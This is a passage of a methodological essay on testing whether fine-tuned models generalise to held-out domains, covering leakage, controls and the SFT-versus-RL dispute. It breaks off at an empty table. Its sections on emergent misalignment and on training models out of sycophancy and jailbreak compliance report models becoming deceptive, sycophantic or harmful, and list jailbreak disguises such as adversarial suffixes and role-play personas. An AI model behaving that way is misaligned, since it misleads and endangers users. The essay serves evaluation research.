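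Papers differ in which data they use to choose a model's settings. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, relies mainly on training-domain validation and warns that oracle selection leaks information. *PEER pressure* (2025) tunes its settings on the test domain, citing earlier work that did the same, but also checks that its method still outperforms the alternatives when validation uses source data or altered copies of that data.

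### When the test becomes a target

A team can avoid all of this within each run and still leak information between runs. Say the first model scores 45 per cent on cars. The team reads the failures, notices that the model rarely asks for measurements, and adds medical examples in which the response asks for a blood pressure reading. The next version scores 52. After ten rounds the score is 70, and the training data still contain nothing about cars. But the team has used the car results to shape those data, and the model might still score 45 on a new domain that exposes different weaknesses.

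Part of such a rise can be luck. Suppose twenty versions each have a true success rate of 60 per cent on car questions. On a test of 300 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 65 on average. Because the versions all answer the same questions, their errors partly coincide and the real inflation would be smaller. More test questions would shrink it further, but the team would still have really been improving its model for cars.

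In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy improves when settings are chosen on the test domain instead of by training-domain validation. Across four groups of three domains, choosing settings separately for each test domain raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. Making one choice for all three domains raised it by 0.04 to 0.72 points, so using several test domains reduces the leak of test information but does not remove it. Yu and colleagues also point out that a researcher can follow a strict selection rule and still leak test information by using earlier test results to decide which range of settings to search.

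Zaveri draws a similar distinction between choosing a setting and designing the rule that chooses it. A rule may use only training domains when applied, even though its author designed it using test results from the same benchmark on which they then report success. The same problem can arise with a recipe for writing fine-tuning data. The remedy is to freeze the whole procedure and then run it once on a domain that played no part in its design. If a team has used results on car repair to guide ten rounds of work, it should call car repair a development domain and write a new test on another subject, such as gardening.

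When a fresh domain is too expensive, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that the holder of the test add random noise to each score before reporting it, so that the developer learns less from each one. The method comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing individual records.

### Evidence that earlier exposure changes results

Image researchers faced the pre-training problem before it became pressing for language models. Most domain-generalisation methods start from a network already trained to label photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Yu and colleagues asked how much of the final score comes from that earlier training. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, with linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer and so relies heavily on what the network had already learned.

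PACS contains seven kinds of object, each shown in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When photos were the held-out domain, linear probing and full fine-tuning did almost equally well, scoring 97.7 and 97.4 per cent. When sketches were held out, linear probing scored 45.9 per cent and full fine-tuning 77.1. Training on the other three domains had contributed almost nothing to accuracy on photos, which the network could already classify. Across the domains tested, linear probing generally did relatively better the more a test domain resembled ImageNet.

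Yu and colleagues recommend starting from networks that learned from images without labels, because with those, full fine-tuning again scores higher than linear probing. On Office-Home, one such network scored 57.3 per cent with full fine-tuning and 43.4 with linear probing. I find this part less convincing. These networks had still seen the photographs, and training without labels may simply produce features that a single final layer cannot use well. In that case, poor linear probing scores would not show that less information about the test domain had leaked.

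In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that had learned to match images with text from the web, on ImageNet. They scored 33 other datasets for how far their images and class names were from ImageNet's, then tested the fine-tuned model on them. Fine-tuning helped less on the more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.756. This result doesn't establish how fine-tuning affects performance on data absent from CLIP's original training, because the scores measure distance only from the fine-tuning data, and a dataset far from ImageNet may be well represented on the web.

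Son and colleagues also cite a more direct experiment, in which other researchers retrained CLIP from scratch on natural images only. Its accuracy on out-of-distribution benchmarks dropped to roughly that of models trained on ImageNet alone. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to new domains therefore came from having seen those domains in training.

The cleanest design comes from protein research. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* (ICML 2026) splits protein sequences into training, validation and test sets with no detectable common ancestry between them, and applies this split to both pre-training and the later task of finding known functional segments. It varies only how much the pre-training data overlap with the test set, keeping the architecture, compute and later training fixed. More overlap made the models substantially better at finding the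 segments in the test set, while training loss, validation perplexity and validation performance hardly changed. A team relying on these usual indicators would have missed the overlap and mistaken the higher test score for better generalisation.

An older study, *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, examines the same problem in predicting how well proteins withstand heat. It compares a split whose test proteins are chosen to differ from the pre-training data with a common split that ignores pre-training, and warns that reported generalisation may not hold for proteins very unlike those in the pre-training set. How much overlap matters may depend on the task. In *A flaw in using pretrained protein language models*, Szymborski and Emad (2026) report inflated scores for predicting which proteins interact. They compared small models whose pre-training excluded related test data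 with ones whose pre-training did not, and note that the inflation does not necessarily extend to other tasks. It would therefore be a mistake to discount every result from a pre-trained model by the same amount, let alone to apply a discount measured on proteins to text.

### Ways to secure non-exposure

The easiest method is to write the test after the model's training data end, or to use a model that predates the test, as Anthropic did for one of its alignment tests. This rules out recall of the test items, which Wu and colleagues found in Qwen's answers to older mathematics problems. But the subject may still be familiar to the model. For example, a new question about brakes may differ from an old one only in the make of the car. The relevant date is the end of the last training phase, including any synthetic data, rather than the end of pre-training. This protection is temporary, because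 later models may train on the published test.

Filters look for test material in the training data, then remove it from either the training data or the test. Text filters search for shared strings, so they miss rewordings, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with a 13-gram filter. *Scaling SMILES-based chemical language models for therapeutic peptide engineering* converts molecules to a standard notation before looking for matches between its pre-training and fine-tuning data, so the same molecule matches even if it was written differently. The overlap was below 3.2 per cent for most datasets but 28.43 per cent for one. The paper takes the low figures as a sign of true generalisation, which is too strong, because a molecule that differs by one atom from one in the pre-training data doesn't count as a match.

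Meaning filters compare numerical representations of texts or use a language model to judge whether two items pose the same problem. They catch many rewordings, but someone has to set the similarity threshold. A strict threshold applied to cars would remove questions about motorcycles and lawnmowers but might still miss a novel in which a character fixes a carburettor. Filtering out a whole domain also requires defining its boundary, and people agree only moderately on where domains end. Both kinds of filter need access to the training data, and neither detects a trait that a teacher model passes on through unrelated text.

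Developers could instead try to remove a domain after training. Son and colleagues did this with CLIP by training it so that a classifier could no longer distinguish its internal representations of certain images from random noise, while continuing to train it on ordinary captioned images. Fine-tuning methods designed to preserve robustness then performed significantly worse. Removal takes far less compute than retraining, but the results are hard to interpret because the procedure may leave some knowledge of the domain in place or damage unrelated abilities.

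With an invented domain, there is no need to search for earlier material on the topic. The uncertainty team could make up a machine, write its manual, and ask questions about repairing it, much as FictionalQA does with made-up events. No earlier text states which valve the machine needs, so the model cannot recall it. But whoever invents the machine, human or model, will build it from familiar parts. Questions about it will still look like repair questions, and a model that learned from mechanics to ask about symptoms can do that here too. Little besides the facts will be new, and the more unfamiliar the team makes the rest, the less the test will resemble anything users will ask.

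The most thorough method is to build a whole artificial world and train a small model in it from scratch. Askin and colleagues did this alongside their experiments with ordinary language. Their world has a stock of "steps", which represent ideas, such as a symptom in a medical question. Each step has its own small grammar that can express it as several different strings of tokens. A domain is a set of steps and rules about which can follow which, and a prompt is a random path through them. A task determines which steps on the path belong in the answer. For instance, one task accepts either the last step or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily call one answer aligned and the other misaligned.

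Researchers pre-trained a model the size of GPT-2 small on every combination of domain and task, fine-tuned it to give aligned answers in all of them, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in a single combination. The misaligned answers spread to other combinations, especially those with a similar domain or task, and task similarity had the stronger effect. When the pre-training data contained a larger share of misaligned examples, the later misalignment spread more broadly for a hard task. This is direct evidence that the content of pre-training can affect how broadly the effects of fine-tuning spread.

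Pre-training covered every domain in this world, so none was unseen. The advantage of the set-up is that the researchers know exactly what the training data contained and can change it, so they could leave a domain out of every phase. Its weakness is that it is very different from the training of real models. The "misaligned" answers have no harmful meaning, and the small model was trained on random paths, not on the large and varied text from which a web-trained model might learn a general tendency to say when it doesn't know something.

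## Choosing the held-out domain and the comparison models

Even if a team carefully keeps a domain out of training, the result can still be hard to interpret. The held-out domain may differ from the training data in a way that has little to do with the team's claim, or the team may compare its model with the wrong one.

### What to hold out

The uncertainty team can hold out scenarios (such as patients and contracts that appear in no training question), a subject (as it does with car repair), a format, or a task. The right choice depends on what the team wants to claim. If it is building a medical assistant, it mostly needs to test on new patients, and a good score on car repair won't help it much. To claim that the model admits uncertainty in general, the team needs to test on at least a new subject and probably a new task.

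Even holding out scenarios takes some care, because two differently worded questions can rest on the same fact. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) study what a model does when a tool, such as a lookup program, returns an answer that conflicts with what the model remembers. Their questions come from longer chains of linked questions. They divide the questions into two halves, keeping each chain and any near-duplicates in the same half. They train on one half and test on the other, then swap the halves. A random split of individual questions would have let some facts appear in both.

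Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, show how much results can depend on whether the test holds out moves, problems or whole domains. They trained a small network to predict the result of an action in nine planning domains, such as stacking blocks or loading a ferry. The network takes its input from a language model that they did not fine-tune. It ranks 128 candidate outcomes and succeeds if the true one is in its top five, which has a 3.9 per cent probability by chance. The network succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time on new moves in problems it had trained on, and 54.6 per cent on new problems in a familiar domain. When the researchers trained it on eight domains and tested it on the ninth, it succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time.

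These percentages aren't fully comparable, because the wrong candidates for familiar problems came from anywhere in the domain, while those for new problems came from the same problem and so looked more like the right answer. On three of the domains, predicting that nothing changes succeeded 73.7 per cent of the time on familiar problems and 36.5 per cent on new ones. A researcher who compares several levels of holdout therefore needs a baseline at each level.

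### Keeping the mechanism the same

Another option is to change the test but keep the same underlying failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI agents that look for ways to train small language models out of ten bad behaviours. These include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each behaviour, the agents try to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. A further benchmark, which must test the same mechanism, stays hidden from them.

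The visible jailbreak benchmarks disguise harmful requests by adding an adversarial string of text at the end, using a role-play persona, or rewording the request. Under the rule, a suitable hidden benchmark might disguise them in some other way, but a test of whether the model leaks private information would not qualify.

A bad score is easier to interpret if the hidden benchmark measures the same failure the method is meant to fix. If it measured a different failure, a method that prevented jailbreaks could still score badly, and we would learn little from the result.

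Under this rule, a good score supports a narrower claim. It can show that training against sycophancy reduces sycophancy under new conditions, but not that it reduces deception. The rule also requires someone to decide in advance which benchmarks share a mechanism, which is partly what the experiment is meant to find out. A model may respond to quite different cues in two benchmarks that are both labeled "deception". When a method fails on the hidden benchmark, its designer can always argue that the benchmark involved a different mechanism.

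For all ten behaviours, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one visible benchmark, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it a validation set. For the final test they used Petri, a tool that audits a model through simulated conversations of up to five turns. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on this test for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

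### Leave-one-domain-out

A single held-out domain may happen to be easy or hard, so it helps to hold out each domain in turn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered this method, called leave-one-domain-out, as a way to choose settings, but it can also serve as the final test. Suppose the uncertainty team writes enough questions about cars to train on them too, giving it four subjects. It fine-tunes the original model four times, leaving out a different subject each time, and tests each new model on the subject it left out. It reports the four gains over the original model and their average. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, describe leave-one-domain-out as the usual way to evaluate image classifiers on new domains.

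The four gains are not four independent pieces of evidence. Any two of the models share two of their three training subjects. The finance questions, for example, help train three of the four models, so if the finance responses happen to be especially clear, the results on cars, law and medicine may all improve together. If each of *k* results has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

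$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With four results and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 1.6 times what the team would calculate by treating the results as independent. The team can't work out the correlation from the four results alone, so it has no simple way to correct for this.

Each result also comes from a different model, and none of the four is the one the team would release. The team would presumably train that model on all four subjects, which would leave no held-out domain to test it on. The average is therefore evidence about the team's training recipe, and it applies to the released model only if we assume that adding a fourth subject doesn't make the model worse.

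An average can also hide the cases where transfer works. When Shlomi and colleagues trained models on one planning domain and tested them on another, the success rate averaged 6.6 per cent. It reached 22.3 per cent when they trained on the ferry domain and tested on a logistics domain, both of which involve moving things between places.

Zhang and colleagues argue that leave-one-domain-out is unreliable on its own. They suggest also measuring how performance changes as the number of training domains grows, and how it varies with the choice of training domains when their number is fixed. To measure the effect of that choice, the uncertainty team could train one model on medicine and law, another on law and finance, and a third on medicine and finance, then test all three on cars. If the car scores ranged from 40 to 70 per cent, the team would know that its result depends heavily on the choice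 of training subjects.

### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison or check | What the team does | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | Tests the original model on the same held-out items | The model already behaved this way |
| Equal compute | Trains a copy for just as long on unrelated data | Any further training would have had this effect |
| Matched control | Trains a copy on the same prompts, with responses that lack the content of interest | The prompts, subject or format caused the change |
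| In-domain positive control | Tests the fine-tuned model on new items from the training domains | The training didn't work, so there was nothing to transfer |
| Capability | Tests general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following | The model became better or worse at everything |
| Coherence | Rates whether the responses make sense | The graders mistook confused text for the behaviour |
| Refusal | Counts refusals separately | The model only declines more or fewer requests |

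The choice of comparison model can considerably change the measured size of an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, most famously writing insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the insecure-code model scored 63.5 per cent, the untuned model 75.5 and the secure-code model 83.0. The insecure-code model was therefore 12 points below the untuned model and 19.5 below the secure-code model.

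Schreiber and Goldstein use the second figure because they want to remove the effects of fine-tuning on code in general. That is reasonable, but it assumes that training on secure code is neutral. If the secure responses made the model more truthful, the 19.5 points include that gain as well as the loss from insecure code.

The uncertainty team would also have trouble finding a neutral control. If it trained a copy of the model on the same 2,700 questions with responses that never mention missing information, the copy would learn to be overconfident, because many of those questions have no settled answer. This would exaggerate the benefit of the real training. A better control might be a copy trained on the original model's own answers to the same questions, for the same number of steps, because it would learn little that is new.

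A matched control trained on the same number of examples, of about the same length, also uses about the same compute as the model being tested. Giving every method the same budget doesn't by itself ensure that the control matches. Chen and colleagues allow each method about 30 minutes on one GPU, which makes the methods comparable with one another, but they judge success on the hidden benchmark against a model with no extra training.

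A model's poor result on a held-out domain is also easier to interpret if we know that another learner could have done well. Shlomi and colleagues gave a symbolic learning program the individual facts about each state in three of their domains. It worked out the rules from the same training data and scored 99.8 per cent on new problems, so the data contained what a learner needed. But the program had cleaner input than the network, so its score doesn't show that the network should have been able to learn the rules from text.

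Besides general checks of capability, coherence and refusal, a study often needs one for the easiest shortcut to a good score. In *MemToC*, a model could resist every wrong answer from a tool by ignoring tools. Varlamov and colleagues therefore count a method as successful only if the model keeps its own correct answers more often when the tool is wrong, with no detectable drop in how often it follows the tool when the tool is right. Supervised fine-tuning of a Mistral model raised the first measure by 41.8 points but lowered the second by 27.6, so it failed. The settled questions in the uncertainty team's test also check for a shortcut.

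### EMERGE, a worked example

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) combine most of these comparisons in EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, separately on each of 13 datasets, which produced 104 fine-tuned models. Earlier work had used these datasets to cause emergent misalignment, and they include insecure code, wrong mathematics and bad career advice.

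The test has 3,202 items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Each item also has one of 15 subject labels, such as code, health or finance, with "other" for the rest. GPT-5 proposed the labels and the researchers reviewed them all.

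The subject labels decide what counts as held out. For a behaviour *b*, with items *E*_b, and a training dataset *D*, the researchers keep

$$E_{b,D} = \{x \in E_b : \mathrm{dom}(x) \neq \mathrm{dom}(D)\},$$

the items whose subject differs from that of the training data. A request for malware, for example, has the label "code", so it drops out for a model trained on insecure code. That leaves 349 of the 400 items on dangerous content. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, the researchers drop the behaviour for that dataset. After training on wrong science, only 49 weapons items remain, so EMERGE gives no weapons result there.

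Three of the datasets train a behaviour across many subjects, and for these a single training example about a subject excludes that subject from the test. For example, a dataset of malicious responses has three examples about vehicles among 4,681, which is enough to exclude every test item about vehicles. Only about half the test items remain for each of these datasets, and only five behaviours stay above the minimum.

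The rule is strict, but it never removes items labelled "other", which include every item on abuse, anti-human sentiment and discrimination. That seems harmless for a model trained on bad advice about cars. It is riskier for a model trained on the dataset of malicious responses, because 1,475 of that dataset's training examples are also labelled "other", and some may closely resemble the test items.

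To measure a shift, Domingues and colleagues compare the rate of misaligned responses before fine-tuning, *r*_b(*M*), with the rate afterwards, *r*_b(*M*′), on the same surviving items:

$$\Delta_b(D) = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}.$$

This expresses the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 0 to 20 per cent gives a shift of 0.2, and a rise from 60 to 80 per cent gives 0.5. Shifts in deception therefore look large next to the raw changes. For example, Gemma-4-31B was already deceptive on about 70 per cent of the deception items, so an average rise of 12 points gave it a shift of 0.425.

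For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control model trains on the same prompts with good responses. Averaged over models and behaviours, the shift was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls. Since the prompts and the amount of training were the same, this is strong evidence that the content of the responses caused the change. However, the controls averaged −0.114 on deception, so training on good responses made the models somewhat more honest.

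The remaining dataset, insecure code, and its control, secure code, have less than 5 per cent of their prompts in common. Training on secure code shifted Ministral-3-14B by 0.275, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090. Part of that model's shift after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on code of any kind.

Average shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes need caution. Ministral lost 6.7 points on the capability tests, exceeding the researchers' 5-point threshold for flagging a result, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect lost capability. Its share of coherent responses also fell by 23 points. Because the shift excludes incoherent responses, it is based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set. The order of the results did not change when the researchers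 recalculated the shifts using only items that had scores both before and after fine-tuning.

Qwen3.8-27B has the opposite problem. Two of the datasets train hallucination and sycophancy, which EMERGE also measures, so the researchers use these datasets as positive controls. Neither behaviour increased in this model after it was trained on the matching dataset. If about 10,000 sycophantic examples don't make a model more sycophantic, its good behaviour elsewhere is weak evidence about whether misalignment spreads. The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method, which trains small add-on matrices, reached only some parts of this model's unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B, which had the second-lowest average, also changed little on its positive controls (0.010 and 0.053).

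These positive controls are rather weak. They use 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy, all on subjects absent from the training data. A model that had learned to flatter users only about politics would fail them, even though its training had worked. New questions on the training subjects would show whether a model that failed had not learned the behavior at all or had learned it only on those subjects.

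Deception rose on average in every model, though by only 0.005 in Qwen3.8-27B, and was the behaviour that shifted most for nine of the 13 datasets. Domingues and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models the eight open-ended questions that most earlier studies used. Scores on these questions correlated well with the average shift (rank correlation 0.84) but often didn't show which behaviour had changed. For example, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, while their discrimination shift was 0.18. Of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A study that tested only one behaviour outside the training domain could easily have picked one that didn't change.

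Each of the 104 combinations has only one training run. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test items, which is why they are so narrow (0.560 to 0.569 for Ministral). They don't account for how much the result would change if the researchers trained the same model again.

### Seeds and checkpoints

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models separately on insecure and secure code, with two seeds. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

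Two of the 12 models met this standard with one seed, and five of 11 did with the other (one model lacked data). Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met it both times. Running each model once could therefore have led to the conclusion that the effect is rare or that nearly half of models show it. The results for the two seeds differ less than these counts suggest, because the counts depend on a cut-off. Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.99 with one seed, which just missed significance, and 2.06 with the other.

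The result also depends on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during each run and looked for the last one that did not differ significantly from the control. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the first seed, this was step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they could avoid it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task.

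They conclude that overtraining causes emergent misalignment and that developers can avoid it. The checkpoint results show that a model can learn the narrow task well before the broad effect becomes detectable. But a gap may exist even when the test finds no significant one, and choosing the last of several checkpoints to pass will favour one that passed by luck. They would need to test the chosen checkpoints on fresh prompts to settle this.

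Early stopping worked much less well when they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the same sentence completions, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90 per cent of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless medical advice overlaps with a test about harm and human safety. The same test was therefore reasonably well separated from the code training but not from the medical training. EMERGE's rule partly addresses this by removing health items after medical training, but it would keep an item about harm in general.

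The two studies' findings on model size may be compatible, because the studies covered different size ranges. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67, but models above 200 billion parameters drive that correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation, and EMERGE includes no models larger than 70 billion.

### Swapping the training and test sets

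If a model trained on dataset A improves on dataset B, the cause may be something peculiar to that pair. Training on B and testing on A provides further evidence. Varlamov and colleagues did this with *MemToC* and a multiple-choice set they built from two existing benchmarks, FaithEval and ARC.

The original direction, training on *MemToC* and testing on the new set, showed some transfer. After preference tuning, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters kept its correct answer against a conflicting value in 78.1 per cent of cases, up from 66.9. When the conflicting value appeared in a passage, the rate rose from 31.4 to 36.1 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate on passages from 24.1 to 28.5 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

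In the swapped direction, the models trained only on the multiple-choice set. Gemma then kept its correct answers on *MemToC* 4.6 points more often, with no loss in following correct tools. Supervised fine-tuning on *MemToC* itself had raised that rate by 17.0 points. Llama's gain of 1.2 points from the multiple-choice set was not significant. Gemma's gain shows that it learned something that doesn't depend on training on *MemToC*'s questions or wording.

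Llama's gain of 1.2 points is harder to interpret because it could be noise or a small real effect. The swap also changes both the training data and the test, and the multiple-choice set may be a poorer source of training examples as well as an easier or harder test. Llama's gain in the other direction still stands, but the lack of clear transfer in this one makes that gain look more dependent on the particular training data.

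After the transfer from *MemToC*, both models were better at keeping a correct answer but worse at abstaining when a question had no answer. Gemma's abstention rate on such questions fell from 28.2 to 20.6 per cent after preference tuning, and Llama's fell from 17.4 to 10.6 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

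## What failure on held-out tests shows: the dispute over supervised fine-tuning

The uncertainty team's model scored 32 per cent on car repair, barely above its starting point, most likely because it had learned a shortcut. Researchers sometimes go further and conclude from such a failure that a model memorised its training data. An influential 2025 paper drew that conclusion about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in general. Other groups have since repeated its experiments or run similar ones, and they found several faults that can produce the same bad score.

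### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared SFT with RL on two tasks. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT so that it would answer in a usable format. They then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each.

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. The prompt gives the values of the face cards. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, and in the OOD test they count as 11, 12 and 13. Given a 4, a 5, a 7 and a king, the formula (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 is correct under the training rule, but the test rule makes the king 13, so the model needs a different formula, such as (13 − 5) × (7 − 4).

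V-IRL is a navigation task based on real streets. The model follows written directions along a route in New York and chooses an action at each point. In training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northeast". In the OOD test it has to use relative directions, such as "slightly left". The prompt again lists the permitted actions.

Both tasks come in a text version and a version with images. The scores below, all measured under the changed rule, are the percentage of hands solved for GeneralPoints and the percentage of individual actions that were correct for V-IRL.

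| Task | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL helped in every row, though in the card game the model still failed to solve about 85 per cent of hands. The gain there also depended on retries. When a checking program reports that a formula is wrong, the model can try again. Chu and colleagues varied the number of tries in the text version and found that RL added 6 points with ten tries but only 0.5 with one.

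The losses from SFT are much larger, at least in navigation. The image version of the card game is a weak test of transfer, because SFT did poorly there even under the training rule. The text version of V-IRL is more informative. A model that picked at random from the six permitted actions would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so a score of 1.3 per cent means the model was making a systematic mistake. Sticking to compass directions would be one such mistake, but it can't be the whole explanation, because "forward" is correct under both rules.

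### Is this memorisation?

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as a model's capacity to produce "near-exact copies of training examples", but their evidence for it is the fall in score under a new rule. A model could fail that test without copying anything if it had learned a good method for solving hands in which kings are worth 10 and applied it to every hand regardless of the prompt.

In the card game, a model could still do very well under the training rule by copying a stored solution for each combination of cards. There are only 1,820 combinations of four card ranks, and fewer that can make 24, while the full training set has 800,000 examples. So neither a good score on freshly dealt hands nor a bad score under the new rule establishes whether the model learned arithmetic.

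Chu and colleagues also argue that the cause is SFT itself rather than the data. When they trained on examples that included mistakes and feedback from the checking program, performance under the new rule still fell. Although these examples were more varied, a king had the same value in all of them.

### Scoring by the old rule

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) starts from that gap. It tests a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GeneralPoints and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training data were 3,981 positions, each paired with the right move, all from 6 × 6 boards with one box. In training, the moves were always called up, down, left and right. In the out-of-distribution tests, the prompt renames them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4.

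After SFT, the Qwen model solved 98 per cent of puzzles with the original move names and the Llama model solved 92 per cent. When the moves were renamed, neither model solved any. Either the models had lost the ability to plan when the prompt changed, or they could still plan but weren't using the new names.

To find out which, Lin and colleagues built what they call a fake environment. The prompt tells the model to answer with numbers, but the scoring program accepts only the old words. A model that can't solve the puzzle scores badly. So does a model that solves it and follows the instructions, because the program rejects its numbers. Only a model that solves the puzzle but ignores the new instructions can score well.

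The Qwen model scored 93 per cent in the fake environment and the Llama model 90, close to their ordinary scores, so both could still play Sokoban. The researchers' explanation is that the list of moves never changed in training, so the models learned to ignore it. In support of this, the share of responses that used permitted move names started high and fell quickly as SFT went on. Memorised boards can't account for the models' skill, because they solved 64 and 53 per cent of puzzles, respectively, on 10 × 10 boards, a size that never occurred in training.

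The card game results were more mixed. The Llama model scored 71 per cent under the training rule, 68 per cent in the fake environment, and zero when face cards counted as 5 or as 7. These scores fit the same explanation, but they would also fit a model that had stored solutions under the old rule. The Qwen model scored only 1 per cent in the fake environment, so it wasn't simply applying the old rule, and its low scores under new rules need some other explanation.

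### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

If the fixed prompt caused the failure, varying it should help. Lin and colleagues replaced the four Sokoban moves with random words in each training example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. In the card game, they trained with several values for the face cards, such as 8 or 9. Separately, they trained on answers that included worked reasoning. The table gives success rates as percentages, with Qwen first and Llama second.

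| Training | Sokoban, moves named 1 to 4 | Cards, faces count 5 | Cards, faces count 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 0 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| SFT with varied prompts | 89 / 91 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 |
| SFT with worked reasoning | 80 / 43 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 |
| SFT with both | 98 / 95 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 69 / 28 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the failures on Sokoban, and success in the fake environment dropped to zero. They also helped a lot when face cards counted as 5, but did almost nothing for the rule Chu and colleagues used (last column).

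That rule requires the model both to read the new values and to calculate with numbers above 10, which it never met in training. Models trained on answers alone also failed when the cards themselves included numbers from 14 to 19, solving 2 per cent of hands. This result would be expected if the models had stored solutions for particular sets of numbers, or had practised arithmetic only on small ones. The original charge of memorisation may therefore be partly right for the card game when the training data contain only answers. When the data included worked reasoning, the same training method reached 86 per cent.

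There are three reasons not to read the table as a win for SFT over RL. The worked reasoning came from a third model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by RL on each task, so the best SFT results depended partly on RL. For each method, they also reported the checkpoint with the best average over scores that included the held-out ones, which is a form of oracle selection. Finally, the Llama model trained with RL reached only 43 per cent on the Sokoban puzzles it trained on, so its low score on renamed moves is weak evidence about transfer.

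Varying the prompt during training also changes what the test measures. After a model has trained on many different names for the moves, a new set of names is much more like a new item from a familiar source. The result shows that the failure came from the training data, but to fix it, the developer had to know in advance which part of the prompt would change.

### When training stops

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the card-game experiment and tested many checkpoints during fine-tuning. Accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for a Llama model and 120 of 800 for a Qwen model, then declined, which they call OOD forgetting. After the peak, accuracy under the training rule kept improving and the loss on new items under that rule kept falling, so the usual signs of overfitting were absent.

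Comparing only the last SFT checkpoint with the RL model gives the result that Chu and colleagues reported, but the SFT model at its peak did better than the RL model. When Jin and colleagues started RL from different SFT checkpoints of the Llama model, RL recovered lost accuracy only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and accuracy never rose above the SFT peak. They think RL needs a reasonable mix of successes and failures to learn from, which a model with too little or too much SFT doesn't provide.

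If a model scored higher on the OOD test at checkpoint 140 than at the end of training, its lower final score can't be explained simply by saying it never had the ability. But the peak is easier to find afterwards than during training because it shows up only on the OOD test, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. A developer who doesn't know how the rule will change has no way to know when to stop, while RL recovers much of the loss without that knowledge.

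Longer SFT can improve performance outside the training domain, as Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight passes through 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, all with correct final answers. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds on subjects outside mathematics.

| Training steps | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
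|---|---|---|---|
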